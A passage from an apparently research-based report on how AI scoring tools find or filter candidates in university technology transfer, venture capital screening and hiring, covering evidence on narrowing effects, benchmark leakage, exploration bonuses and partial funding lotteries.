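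The design also tests the outreach more than the score, since any academic might respond to a colleague who has read their paper and thinks it could become a product. To learn what the score adds, the institute could contact a third group of researchers chosen without it and compare their disclosures with those of the high scorers.

The institute's account doesn't mention licences or start-ups, which usually take longer than a few months. It also doesn't compare the quality of the new inventions with that of the usual ones. Wang declared competing interests in his *Nature* article, and the institute tested its own product, so it would be valuable for another university to repeat the test. That may be possible, because Northwestern Innovation Institute's *Bridge* network offers similar tools to other universities for free.

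### Do more disclosures mean better inventions?

Each disclosure takes staff time, so an office that receives twice as many weak ones is worse off. Universities still like to report rising numbers of disclosures. Vanderbilt University's *Records made to be broken* (2026), for example, reported a record 267, up 16% in a year.

Peláez, Yang and colleagues, in *More Disclosure, Better Inventions?*, studied an American engineering university where disclosures surged after it reorganised its commercialization units in 2022. They set out four possible explanations with different effects on quality:

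- Scientists start disclosing weaker inventions, so average quality falls.
- Junior researchers discover that the office exists and bring inventions of all kinds, so the average hardly changes.
- Scientists who used to take good inventions elsewhere start using the office, so the average rises.
- Star scientists who had found the office too slow or bureaucratic return to it, so the average rises.

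The researchers trained their own version of the Masclans score and applied it to about 33,000 of the university's papers from 2019 to 2025. Scientists had disclosed inventions linked to 1.8% of the papers in the lowest third of scores, 5.4% in the middle third and 11.9% in the highest. After 2022, a score 0.1 higher was associated with a disclosure rate about 2 percentage points higher, compared with about 1.2 points higher before then.

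An influx of weak inventions would produce the opposite result. Pelaez adds in a later abstract that the change came mainly from researchers with high-scoring papers who had not dealt with the office before, and from star scientists who became more active. The first group resembles the people Northwestern contacted.

However, Peláez and colleagues studied only one university, and the reorganisation changed several things at once. They also measured predicted potential, not sales. In the Masclans data, the score stopped predicting licences and revenue once an office had invested, so higher-scoring disclosures may not bring more income. Peláez and colleagues could match only 838 of the 1,908 disclosures to a paper, so the other 56% have no score. If the extra disclosures included many weak inventions without a publication, this method would miss them.

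### Fields that industry already uses

A score trained on past patent citations will favour the kinds of research that firms have patented before. Masclans and colleagues excluded the social sciences. Among the eleven fields they included, the AUROC was above 0.85 in the health, physical and biological sciences but only 0.73 in computing, where people patent fewer of their innovations.

Their examples from the bottom quarter of scores include a study of how weather affects roofing tiles reinforced with plant fibre. The study might well be useful to builders, but no patents cited it. The examples also include a control theory paper that a renewed patent cited, so its low score was a mistake even by the model's own standard.

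General-purpose language models have the same tendency. Tao, Thelwall and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?*, used GPT-5 mini to estimate the patent impact of 107,615 biotechnology-related papers. The rank correlation between its scores and patent citations was 0.49 for papers in pharmacology, but only 0.11 in the social sciences and 0.06 in business. When scores and citations were averaged by field, the correlation was 0.90. The model therefore predicts which fields attract patents much better than it predicts which individual papers do, so an office that sorted all its papers by such a score would largely be sorting them by department.

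The same study is weaker evidence about forecasting because its papers date from 1980 to 2015, and GPT-5 mini's training data may have included information about their later success. Masclans and colleagues avoided most of this problem by training a new model for each year, although SciBERT had been trained on some later papers.

McCarthy, Amarasiri and Gong (2026), in *Translation Readiness Index*, trained a model to tell papers that describe the same invention as a patent from papers that don't. To reduce the influence of field, they drew both kinds from the same journals, years and subfields where possible. The model's AUROC was 0.77, so it had some ability to distinguish the two kinds even when they came from similar places. The researchers warn that their index can undervalue work that reaches the public through clinical guidelines, policy or open-source software, and that nobody should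 use it alone to decide on funding, hiring or promotion.

Ranking papers only against others in their field would prevent biology from crowding out computing, but it would not help findings that are useful in ways nobody patents. The scores also favour science with fairly immediate uses, and Masclans and colleagues say their measure does not suit early work that may take decades to reach a product. Wang worries that universities pursuing useful research could push scientists towards today's most popular ideas and away from those that would help most in the future.

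### Researchers whom firms overlook

The best argument for these scores is that people already choose in a biased way. When firms search for science by reputation, good work by unknown researchers goes unread. A model that sees only the abstract can't be impressed by a famous name. (GPT-5 mini, in contrast, was given the authors' names and funding sources, and Tao and colleagues warn that such scores may reflect prestige.)

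Among papers scoring in the top quarter for commercial potential, Masclans and colleagues found that renewed patents cited 17.2% of those with a commercially prominent author and 10.1% of those without one. The gap between papers from prominent universities and those from other universities was much smaller, at 14.7% against 12.3%, and was not significant after controlling for author and journal prominence. A little-known scientist at a famous university may therefore need more help attracting commercial attention than a well-known scientist at an obscure one.

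Reputation may not explain the whole gap. Prominent researchers' work could be more useful in ways an abstract doesn't reveal, such as having a working prototype or a team ready to develop it. The researchers also report that 79% of the highest-scoring papers that no renewed patent cited came from institutions outside the top quarter for prominence. If each quarter contained the same number of papers, 75% would come from those institutions by chance, so the figure would be only weak evidence of neglect.

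Better searching would also close only part of the gap between universities, because most of the difference was in the kind of research they produced. In their 2023 draft, the researchers found that the average score of a university's papers accounted for about 60% of the variation in how often patents cited them.

Women may gain more than men from commercial-potential scores. Wang reports that male faculty typically patented their work two to ten times as often as female faculty, depending on the university and discipline, but patents cited the two groups' papers at rates that did not differ significantly. An office that waits for disclosures would hear mostly from men, but it would also find women if it looked for papers cited by companies.

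### Matching inventions with companies

Once a technology transfer office has an invention, it needs to find a company that wants it. Matching platforms compare what universities have with what companies appear to need. Northwestern's Bridge network includes a "partner finder" that lists firms already drawing on a university's research. Those firms are a sensible place to start, but the list leaves out any firm that has never cited the university's work, even if that firm has the most to gain.

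A broader project in New Jersey received $50,000 from the US National Science Foundation for the year to August 2026. The team is combining patents, open-access papers and inventories of laboratory equipment into a knowledge graph, a database that records how things are connected. A language model uses these connections to match discoveries with investors, companies and community organisations. Because it bases matches on what an invention does and what a partner might need, it could suggest pairs with no shared history. Commercial services such as FirstIgnite also offer companies a searchable database and connections to academic experts.

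There is much less evidence for such platforms than for the scores. The NSF award funds interviews with possible users and market research, and the team planned to track search accuracy, match quality and the time to first contact. A platform could do well on all of these without leading to any licences. Companies and universities that sign up are also likely to be the ones already looking for partners, so a count of deals made through a platform would include some that would have happened anyway.

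A university could run a fairer test by listing a random half of its existing inventions on a platform, marketing the rest in the usual way, and comparing the number of licences and start-ups from each half several years later. Some investors use similar models to decide which companies to meet, so the start-ups could be scored again.

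## Start-up screening by venture capital firms

A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young companies and takes shares in return. It profits when one of these companies is sold to a bigger one or lists on a stock exchange. Its investors, known as limited partners, are usually institutions such as pension funds.

Partners at venture capital firms can meet only a small fraction of start-up founders, and they have traditionally met them through people they know. Crumling (2024), in *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists*, cites research showing that about 60% of deals come through an investor's professional network. Over two-thirds of American venture capital activity takes place in California, Massachusetts and New York, and a founder elsewhere with no connections may never get a meeting.

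Venture capital firms now use software for part of their start-up screening. Ronco and Barontini (2024) surveyed European venture capitalists for *Artificial Intelligence in Venture Capital operations* and found that their use of AI had increased.

### From a thousand leads to a few dozen

The most detailed account of how this works is *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital*, by Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026). Between May and December 2025, they interviewed 30 people at firms that use AI heavily, mostly in Europe and North America. They deliberately chose early adopters, so their account describes the most automated firms rather than typical ones.

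Venture capital firms buy data on start-ups from companies such as Harmonic, PitchBook, Crunchbase and Dealroom, then add data from public registers and material they collect from the web. Their systems look for newly registered companies, sudden hiring, rising web traffic, product launches and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some also search scientific publications and university technology transfer channels. Larger firms tend to build their own systems, while many smaller ones set filters on a vendor's platform.

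A model turns pitch decks, websites and founder profiles into comparable entries and scores them. Some scores emphasise the business, some its recent growth and others the founders. A founder might earn points for senior jobs, the successful sale of an earlier company, a place on an accelerator programme or backing from well-regarded investors. One firm ignores founders' characteristics and looks at how well a start-up's existing investors have done. This method builds in a Matthew effect, in which a start-up that has already attracted a successful investor finds it easier to attract another.

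Most of the data-driven firms set a threshold, and a person reviews only the start-ups that score above it. At one firm, the system cuts about 1,000 leads a week to a few dozen. Reviewing all 1,000 at ten minutes each would take a person 167 hours, which helps explain why firms want the software. An interviewee at another firm estimated that only the top 5% to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention.

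Some firms set a low screening threshold, letting through more weak candidates to avoid missing unusual founders. Others rely more on performance data, especially for companies old enough to have it.

Interviewees said some founders now fill their websites and profiles with the keywords and categories they expect AI systems to favor. Some investors see this as resourceful and rely on later meetings to identify empty pitches, while others have added checks.

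### Who decides

People make the final investment decision in nearly all of these firms. Limited partners expect a person to be accountable for it, and some regulated settings require a documented human signature. Several firms tried letting AI cast an indicative vote, but they found the models too agreeable or too fragile to give an independent opinion. Hellmann and colleagues found two exceptions. One firm's investment committee consists of two partners and a model, and it considers a deal only if the model is in favour. The other has no committee and invests when several models agree, always on terms that another investor has set.

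Sapphire Capital Partners, a British fund manager, sorts applications with a system called DealsFlow. According to *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026), the software may automatically reject an application that scores below a threshold, but only a person can approve one. Anyone who overrides the system's recommendation must write a justification, so disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Requiring human approval protects the fund's money from bad investments, but it doesn't protect good start-ups from being wrongly rejected, as happened to CRANE's applicants.

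Several of the firms that Hellmann and colleagues studied also use data on their existing investments to screen start-ups, so they learn most about the kinds of company they already back.

Investors can check their rejections more easily than grant funders can, because a start-up they turn down can raise money elsewhere. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, followed more than 8,000 deals that one early-stage firm had considered, and 30% of the start-ups went on to raise at least $1 million in venture capital. A firm that keeps a list of its rejections can therefore find many of its false negatives, but it can't learn what a start-up that nobody funded would have done with the money.

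### Backward-similarity

Bonelli (2023) studied how a firm's investments change after it adopts such tools. The paper, *Data-driven Investors*, later appeared in the *Review of Financial Studies* and covers dozens of firms that built their own platforms to track and score start-ups. According to Crumling, Bonelli used job postings to infer which firms had adopted the technology. Few firms publish details of their software, but they have to advertise for people to build it.

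Bonelli's main measure is backward-similarity, which compares the text of a start-up's business description with the descriptions of earlier venture-backed start-ups in the same industry. A new restaurant-booking app would score high if investors had already funded a dozen similar apps. The measure depends on wording, so a novel company that describes itself in fashionable terms could look more familiar than it is.

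After adopting the technology, firms invested more in backward-similar start-ups and got better at choosing among them, backing more companies that survived and raised further money. According to HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, an interview with Bonelli, this improvement appeared only among familiar businesses. Over the same period, the firms became less likely to back companies that listed on a stock exchange or obtained highly cited patents. Neither the interview nor the study's abstract gives the size of these changes.

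Bonelli's explanation is that data help investors forecast outcomes that occur often in the records. Suppose a model learns from 10,000 past start-ups, of which 3,000 raised a second round and 50 became major successes. It has plenty of examples for learning what leads to a second round, but only 50 of major success, and those 50 companies may have little in common except that they were unlike earlier ones.

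DealsFlow shows how a system can build in this preference. It compares each application with the fund's past deals on seven features, including sector, stage and business model. If at least three similar deals received funding, their results can raise or lower the new company's estimated chances by up to 35 percentage points. A company unlike any the fund has backed is not penalized for similar companies' failures, but it also gets no boost from their successes. Tang and Carson did not test the effect of this adjustment.

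### Amazon's cloud as a natural experiment

A firm that buys screening software might already have been growing more cautious, in which case its portfolio would have changed anyway. To separate the software's effect from that of growing caution, Bonelli used the launch of Amazon's cloud computing service in 2006. Founders of web and software companies could rent computers instead of buying them, so many more people started such companies. Investors in those industries had more candidates to assess and a stronger reason to automate. Amazon did not launch the service in response to investors' caution, so changes in the portfolios of the investors most affected are better evidence of the effect of screening technology.

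The argument holds only if the cloud changed these firms' choices mainly through automation. The cloud might also have filled their industries with cheap start-ups that resembled one another, in which case a firm choosing by hand would have funded more familiar businesses too. The natural experiment is stronger evidence for Bonelli's conclusion than a simple before-and-after comparison, but weaker than random assignment.

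If investors do prefer familiar businesses, founders may start more of them. Mazet Sonilhac raises this possibility as an open question in *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*. Founders who already rewrite their profiles to suit the software change only the description, which takes little effort. Choosing a different business to start would matter far more, and future models would then learn from the resulting companies.

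### One hundred investments

A fund that backs fewer failures can still lose money. The table shows two invented funds that each put $1 million into 100 start-ups.

| Result of the investment | Return per $1 million | Fund without AI | Fund with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | $0 | 60 | 45 |
| Modest success | $1.5 million | 38 | 54 |
| Major success | $50 million | 2 | 1 |
| Total returned | | $157 million | $131 million |

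The fund with AI has 15 fewer failures than the other fund, but it returns 1.31 times its money, compared with 1.57 times for the other. If it had only one major success, it would need 72 modest successes and no more than 27 failures to catch up. Without any major success it could not catch up, since even 100 modest successes would return only $150 million.

The result depends on how large the biggest successes are. If each returned 10 times the investment instead of 50, the fund with AI would do better, with $91 million against $77 million. The two funds do equally well when a major success returns 24 times the investment. A firm that invests in mature companies, where returns of that size are rare, may therefore be right to prefer the safer portfolio.

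Early results would also favour the fund with AI. Failures and second rounds of funding show up within a few years, but a start-up typically takes 8 to 12 years to reach a stock market listing or a large sale, so the fund would appear to be ahead for most of that time.

Luck also makes the comparison harder. If every investment had a 2% chance of becoming a major success, a fund with 100 investments would have at most one about 40% of the time. If the chance were only 1%, the fund would still have two or more about 26% of the time. One portfolio therefore can't show which method is better at finding winners. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026), a study of start-ups founded between 2010 and 2022, makes the same point about real portfolios, where rare extreme successes drive the totals and make skill hard to distinguish from chance.

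Hellmann and colleagues think people can back an unlikely company out of conviction, which a model can't form. They also concede that future winners look almost identical to bad ventures at the start, which is as much a problem for people as for models. At the firm that Jang and Kaplan studied, the start-ups it examined more closely did better on average, but only 13% of those it invested in went on to raise more than $25 million.

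Firms can also protect unusual companies by counting disagreement in their favour. Some firms let one partner make an early investment that most of the committee opposes. Hellmann and colleagues also cite a study of MIT venture competitions in which the ventures that divided opinion did better. A single score with a threshold puts such companies at a disadvantage, because averaging strong praise with strong doubts produces a middling number.

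### New places and new founders

Crumling's results suggest that data-driven firms make more varied investments. Crumling studied 927 American venture capital firms between 2010 and 2022 and counted a firm as data-driven from the date it hired its first data scientist or similar specialist, excluding people hired to help the start-ups themselves. In the 2024 draft, data-driven firms made 15% more investments a year outside California, Massachusetts and New York than they had before. In areas where investors had made fewer than 25 deals in five years, the increase was 60%, which amounts to 0.15 investments a year, or one more every six or seven years.

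In a later summary for ECGI, a research network on corporate governance, Crumling reports that data-driven firms make about 20% more investments a year outside their usual regions and industries. The total number of investments does not explain the increase. The effect was strongest in regions with little venture capital, among first-time founders and among founders who had not attended elite universities. Some investors whom Hellmann and colleagues interviewed fear the reverse, that models trained on past deals will favour founders who resemble those already funded. Still, a system that scans every company with a website can evidently reach more outsiders than a partner can through personal contacts.

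A growing firm might hire data scientists while expanding into new regions, without one causing the other. Crumling therefore compared data-driven firms with firms that hired a new general partner in the same year. The two groups made about the same number of investments, but the data-driven firms invested more outside their usual territory. Crumling also used firms' earlier contact with AI and the timing of their fundraising to isolate the effect of adoption, and the results held.

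The companies outside a firm's usual territory were no more likely than the others to raise an early second round. But among those that survived the early rounds, a higher share went on to a stock market listing or a high-quality acquisition.

Success rates that count only surviving start-ups can mislead. Suppose a firm backs 100 distant and 100 nearby start-ups, gives up early on 60 of the distant ones and 40 of the nearby ones, and ends with four major successes in the distant group and five in the nearby group. The success rate among survivors is 10% for the distant group and about 8% for the nearby group, although the nearby group produced more major successes. Crumling's 2024 draft suggests that counting only survivors is not the whole explanation, because it found that distant start-ups were more likely both to fail and to succeed on a large scale.

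After a data-driven firm made its first investment in a region with little venture capital, activity there rose by 10% to 30%, with more start-ups funded, more investors and more patents. Crumling thinks the first investment draws other investors' attention to the region. But data-driven firms also choose places where entrepreneurship is already growing, according to the 2024 draft. Some of those regions would probably have attracted more money anyway, so the 10% to 30% is best read as an upper estimate of the first investment's effect.

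### Wider on the map, narrower in kind

Bonelli and Crumling can both be right because they measured different things. For example, a San Francisco firm that has always funded California companies making software for dentists might use a new system to find a similar company in Ohio, run by a first-time founder. The firm would have widened its search by Crumling's measure, but by Bonelli's it would have backed another familiar business.

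Investors that move into another industry may not be funding novel start-ups either. Bonelli compares a start-up with earlier ones in its own industry, while Crumling looks at whether the industry is new to the investor. A software investor's first logistics company could be similar to many that have already received funding.

The two studies conflict more directly over major successes, which became less common in the portfolios of the adopters Bonelli studied but more common among the distant investments of the adopters Crumling studied. Here too, both findings could be true if distant companies are a small part of each portfolio. The studies also date adoption differently, one by job postings and the other by hires, so they may not classify the same firms as adopters.

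To test this explanation, researchers could sort every investment made by one set of firms by place (familiar or new to the firm) and by business (backward-similar or novel). If the explanation is right, adopters' portfolios should gain mainly backward-similar businesses in new places. If novel businesses in new places grew just as fast, something else would have to explain the loss of major successes. The test would require business descriptions, founders' backgrounds, adoption dates and about ten years of outcomes.

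It would also require data on the start-ups that each firm turned down, such as Jang and Kaplan's. Without them, nobody can tell whether the software ranked novel companies low or whether none had applied. A firm could learn more by sending its partners a few randomly chosen start-ups from below the threshold, without showing them the scores.

### Language models as start-up pickers

Most of the firms in these two studies adopted their tools before modern language models arrived. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tests the newer models on profiles of 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies founded between 2010 and 2018. Each profile describes the founder's education, jobs and earlier companies without names, places or dates. A founder counted as successful if the company was sold or went public for more than $500 million, or raised more than that. By this measure, 810 founders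 (9%) succeeded.

Nine models from 2024 and 2025 predicted from the profiles who would succeed. Precision is the share of a model's picks that succeeded, and recall is the share of all successes that it picked.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Approximate number of founders picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 450 |
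| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 2,800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 4,400 |

Chen and colleagues ranked the models by a score that gives precision more weight than recall, reasoning that a bad investment costs more than a missed one. GPT-4o ranked first. The invented funds show a problem with that weighting, because an investor who depends on a few enormous winners can lose more by missing one than by backing many failures.

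Only about 1.9% of founders actually succeed on this scale, so every model's precision would drop in practice. If GPT-4o kept the same rates of hits and false alarms, about 7.4% of its picks would succeed. Chen and colleagues put the figure at 5.6% for leading venture capital firms and 3.2% for the accelerator Y Combinator.

That comparison does not show that the model is the better investor. A leading firm can only back founders who accept its money, and its reputation and contacts help the companies it does back. The models also had only the founder's background as input. Jang and Kaplan found that a strong team predicted who got initial funding, while the market and the product better explained long-term success. A screener that judges only founders could repeat investors' mistake of giving the team too much weight.

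### Models that may know the answer

A model that recognises a famous founder can recall the outcome instead of predicting it. In an early trial, OpenAI's o3, with access to web search, took under two minutes to name a biotechnology founder from a profile that contained no names. Chen and colleagues therefore asked models to identify 300 successful founders. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro named 77% of them from lightly edited profiles and 15% from the final versions. Without web search, DeepSeek-R1 named 17% from the lightly edited profiles and 1% from the final versions.

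Recognizing a founder also reveals something about the outcome, since small trials suggested that models identify successful founders about three times as often as unsuccessful ones. On the lightly edited profiles, GPT-4o's precision rose from 29% to 46%, and o3's recall rose from 7% to 21%. These profiles also contained more useful information, but Chen and colleagues suspect that recognition explains most of the gain. A test that only hides founders' names can therefore make a model look much better than it is. The problem grows as models improve, because newer models have more information about what became of these companies.

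Tang and Carson met a related problem when they tested DealsFlow at Sapphire. The system has a language model rate each pitch deck in six categories, and lowers a high rating if no outside source supports the deck's claims. On 142 investments at least three years old, its score separated the companies that the fund later wrote off from the rest with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for a language model without these safeguards and 0.64 for a simple statistical model using only the application form. But part of its accuracy may come from hindsight, because it searched today's web, which has more information about successful companies. It found outside support for 64% of the factual categories for companies that had more than doubled in value, and 38% for companies that had failed.

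Investment dates can also make a system look more skilled than it is. Sapphire had written off none of the 73 investments it made in the two years before the test, because they were too recent to have failed. Across the full portfolio of 243, the year of investment alone gave an AUROC of 0.72, so Tang and Carson left out the recent investments. The test also included only companies that had received funding, so the results can't show how the system would treat applications that Sapphire normally rejects.

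*Generative AI powered venture screening*, by Vismara, Latifi and colleagues, describes the largest screening test by number of companies. It reports that a language-model agent categorised 61,814 early-stage ventures more efficiently and better than people did. Categorising a company helps an investor see whether it fits the fund's interests, but gives little indication of whether it will succeed, which is harder to judge. One of the researchers works at Freigeist Capital, a German venture capital firm.

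Investors are involved in much of this research. Two of the four people behind the DealsFlow paper work at Sapphire, and the venture firms Earlybird and UVC Partners funded *DIALECTIC* (2026), which tested a group of cooperating AI agents on Earlybird's past deals. Outside researchers could hardly get such data without the firms' help, but a firm that promotes its technology to its investors has a reason to prefer favorable results.

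The savings in time are easier to establish. On 20 new applications, DealsFlow cut analysts' work from 44.7 to 18.9 minutes per application, including the time spent correcting its reports, 70% of which needed at least one correction. Small firms may soon be able to screen with very little data of their own. *Predicting Startup Success Using Large Language Models* (Maarouf, Bakiaj and Feuerriegel, 2026) notes that many firms know the outcomes of only a few dozen early-stage start-ups, and describes a method that shows a language model a small set of past cases. If a firm used its own deals as those cases, the model would judge new start-ups by comparison with companies the firm had already chosen.

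### Whether investors will miss the same companies

The nine models that Chen and colleagues tested picked anywhere from about 40 to 4,400 founders, so a founder's chances would depend heavily on which model an investor used. The study did not measure whether the models picked the same founders. The models could rank founders in much the same order and differ only in how many they pick. The eleven models that chose research papers shared most of their ranking, but nobody has published the same comparison for start-ups.

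Shared data are a more immediate source of overlap. Interviewees told Hellmann and colleagues that when enough firms subscribe to the same vendors, they receive the same alerts and pursue the same companies. Founders who appear in those databases benefit, since several investors may call in the same week and give them a choice. Firms weight the same facts differently, though, and some are building private data sources or approaching founders before their companies appear in the shared databases.

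A company missing from the databases gets no score from any subscriber's system, so investors could all miss it even if each set its own threshold with care. Chen and colleagues warn that LinkedIn and Crunchbase, which supplied the profiles they used, cover technology companies and publicly visible founders better than other industries, self-funded businesses and underrepresented groups.

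## How the cases compare, and which designs widen or narrow the field

The eight cases differ in what their scores predict and in what happens to the candidates they pass over. In the table, a system "finds" candidates if it brings forward some that people would probably have missed, and "removes" candidates if it takes them out of a process they had already entered. Variety means the range of papers, topics, places or kinds of business that receive attention or money.

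| Case | What it allocates | Training target or ranking signal | Finds or removes | Does a person see the rejected? | Does anyone observe how the rejected turn out? | Measured effect on variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper listings and search | Researchers' reading time | Order of arrival (arXiv); mainly citations (Google Scholar) | Ranks, and a low rank can amount to removal | Yes, if they read far enough | Yes, through later citations | Disputed: 14% fewer distinct articles cited per extra year of online back issues, but citations across science have spread out |
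| Language models choosing citations | Places in reference lists | No explicit target; preferences learned in training | Finds | Only if the author also searches | Yes, other authors can cite them | Narrower in experiments: the top tenth of papers got 23% to 30% of citations, against 15.6% by chance |
| AI research tools | Scientists' working time | None; use is highest where data are plentiful | Neither; they speed up some topics | There are no candidates to reject | No, if nobody studies the question | Mixed: AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range, but AlphaFold raised basic research on proteins without known structures by 15% to 40% |
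| "la Caixa" Foundation | Expert reviews of proposals | Outside experts' past scores | Removes | Yes, two people read each flagged proposal | Only in the 2022 trial, where one of 86 won | Not measured |
| CRANE | Expert reviews of proposals | Unknown | Removes | Not until CRANE agreed to reassess them | Not so far | Not measured |
| MIT Solve | Judges' time | GPT-4's estimate, guided by past staff decisions | Removes | Yes, with the AI's recommendation in view | No, but experts rated the entries | Not measured; screeners passed 57% of entries instead of 68% |
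| Commercial-potential scores | The attention of university staff and firms | Citation in a patent that its owner renewed | Finds | Sometimes, since scientists can still disclose | Yes, firms can still cite the paper | Not measured; outreach more than doubled the disclosure rate |
| Start-up screening | Partners' meetings with founders | Past deals, funding rounds and growth | Finds and removes | Usually not | Often, when other investors back them | Wider in place (15% more investments outside the three main states), narrower in kind |

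Researchers have measured variety in only four of the eight cases. None of the four is a system that only removes candidates, so there is no direct evidence on whether AI screening of proposals narrows what gets funded.

### Finding and removing

A system that finds candidates should tend to widen the field, because it adds to the ones people would have considered anyway. Anyone it overlooks is usually no worse off than before. For example, a scientist whom Northwestern's staff never wrote to can still file a disclosure. A system that removes candidates should tend to narrow the field, because it takes away a chance they already had, and its mistakes fall on whichever kinds of work it scores badly.

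Two of the finders fit this expectation. Northwestern's outreach brought in scientists who had not recently been in contact with the office, and data-driven investors reached founders in regions they had previously ignored. Language models that choose citations do not fit, because although they also bring papers to an author's attention, they keep choosing the same ones. The limited number of places may explain the difference, since Alemohammad and colleagues found no measurable favourites until they limited the models to ten citations.

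Tools that find candidates can narrow a field in the same way when capacity is fixed. Suppose a technology transfer office can evaluate 100 inventions a year and receives 100, half of them from biology. A new tool finds 20 more, 18 of them from biology, so the office now has 68 biology inventions and 52 others. If it still evaluates only 100, chosen at random, the number it evaluates from outside biology falls from 50 to about 43, even though the tool rejected no inventions. An office that wants a wider field has to add staff time along with the tool.

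There is little evidence on removers. In the "la Caixa" trial, the checkers turned down two proposals that went on to win funding, one of the 86 in the table and one that no model had flagged. Both were very unlike the programme's usual projects. This pattern fits a narrowing of the field, but with only two proposals it could easily be a coincidence.

### Targets taken from past selection

Four of the systems learn from people's past choices: those at the "la Caixa" Foundation and MIT Solve, the commercial-potential scores, and the start-up screening. They may therefore reproduce old preferences, including the bad ones.

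*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes two common shortcuts that make this worse: training a model to predict whom a recruiter chose to interview, and counting everyone the recruiter turned down as a failure. Both treat the recruiter's decision as if it were correct, and the paper cites earlier work that found such models more biased against racial minorities. The "la Caixa" Foundation's plan to put removed proposals in the bottom class is a version of the second shortcut.

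Start-up screening fits the prediction best, since adopters moved towards businesses that resembled earlier ones. Commercial-potential scores fit it only partly. They reproduce firms' preferences among fields, but a model that sees only abstracts can't directly copy firms' preference for famous authors. What a model copies depends on its inputs as well as its target.

A system can also narrow attention without such a target. arXiv's list ordered papers by arrival time, and AI research tools don't select topics.

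### Loops and single steps

In a complete feedback loop, a system's choice changes who gets attention, that attention changes the record of citations, grants or deals, and the new record changes the system's next choice. Two experiments have demonstrated this whole sequence, the Music Lab with people choosing songs and Chupilkin's study with AI agents choosing economics papers. Nobody has demonstrated all of it for any of the eight cases in real use.

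arXiv comes close. Accidental first place raised the median citations of astrophysics papers by 44%, but each day's list started afresh, so those citations had no effect on later lists. Google Scholar's ranking does depend largely on citations, but researchers have not measured how many extra citations a high rank brings. The twelve rounds of models citing models contained no loop, and the models' preferences neither faded nor grew stronger with repetition.

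Three other cases could produce a feedback loop, but there is no evidence that any has. The "la Caixa" Foundation retrains its models every year, several venture capital firms feed their own portfolios back into their screening, and firms could start citing the papers that commercial-potential scores recommend. To show a loop, researchers would have to find that earlier choices caused later ones to drift.

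The best evidence of a feedback loop in research funding comes from a study that did not involve AI. Trattner and LaRosa describe this 2018 study, in which Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared early-career Dutch applicants just above and just below a funding line. The two groups had nearly identical review scores, but over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much further funding. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied less often. The researchers did not find that the winners' research achievements explained the gap. An AI model that treats past grants as a sign of merit would carry this advantage forward.

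### Exploration bonuses

A model that picks only the candidates with the highest predicted success learns little about unfamiliar ones. An exploration bonus raises the scores of candidates whose predictions are uncertain, so the model picks some of them and uses their results to improve later predictions.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés alone. The researchers built one model that ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed, and another that used

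score = Ŷ + 1.96 × B, with B = √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)),

where Ŷ is the estimated chance of being hired, x is the applicant's recorded features, x̄ is the average of those features, and V measures how much each feature has varied among past cases. The bonus B is large when an applicant is unusual in ways that past data barely cover.

For a single yes-or-no feature that few people have, B is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of past cases with that feature. Suppose a company has interviewed 2,600 people, 100 of whom had theatre degrees. The model estimates that 5% of theatre graduates and 15% of everyone else would be hired. The bonus adds about 19 points for theatre graduates and 1 point for the others, so theatre graduates lead 24 to 16. After 300 more interviews with theatre graduates, their bonus falls to about 9 points. If the estimate is still 5%, they trail 14 to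 16, and the company stops favouring them. If they have done better than expected, their higher estimate keeps them ahead.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model without a bonus | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with a bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models would have chosen better than the recruiters by the company's own standard, but the model with an exploration bonus increased diversity while the other reduced it. The bonus increased the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees even when the model had no information about race or gender. In the short run, the model with the bonus yielded about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the model that did not explore. When Li and colleagues looked only at applicants the company had interviewed, they found no clear difference in quality between the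 two models.

These are estimates from old records. The company had no interview results for people it never interviewed, which is known as the selective labels problem, so the researchers had to infer them from similar people it did interview. Nobody has run the method live in this company, and Li and colleagues knew of no commercial hiring tool that used it. They suggest that it could also apply to investing and research funding.

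The strongest objection to using it there is that an unusual proposal may not be promising. A funder's model would score text rather than a résumé's fixed set of features, and a confused proposal can differ from past proposals as much as a brilliant one does. A funder would need to require a minimum standard of quality before applying the bonus. Learning would also be slow. The company finds out fairly soon whether an interviewee gets a job, but a grant takes years to produce results and a start-up can take a decade, so a funder might back several rounds of an unproven method before learning that it does not work.

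### Partial lotteries

Peer reviewers often can't tell which of several close competitors is better. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Haining Wang, 2026) cites an Australian study that simulated different choices of reviewers for 2,705 applications. Of the 620 that had won funding, 59% would have lost under some choices of reviewers, and 9% of all the applications would have won under every choice. Partial lotteries address this problem by having experts judge the proposals and then choosing at random among those that are about equally good.

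The simplest funding lottery draws winners from every proposal above a quality threshold. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the users of this design. The strongest objection, which the paper also raises, is that a lottery can fund a proposal clearly weaker than one it rejects.

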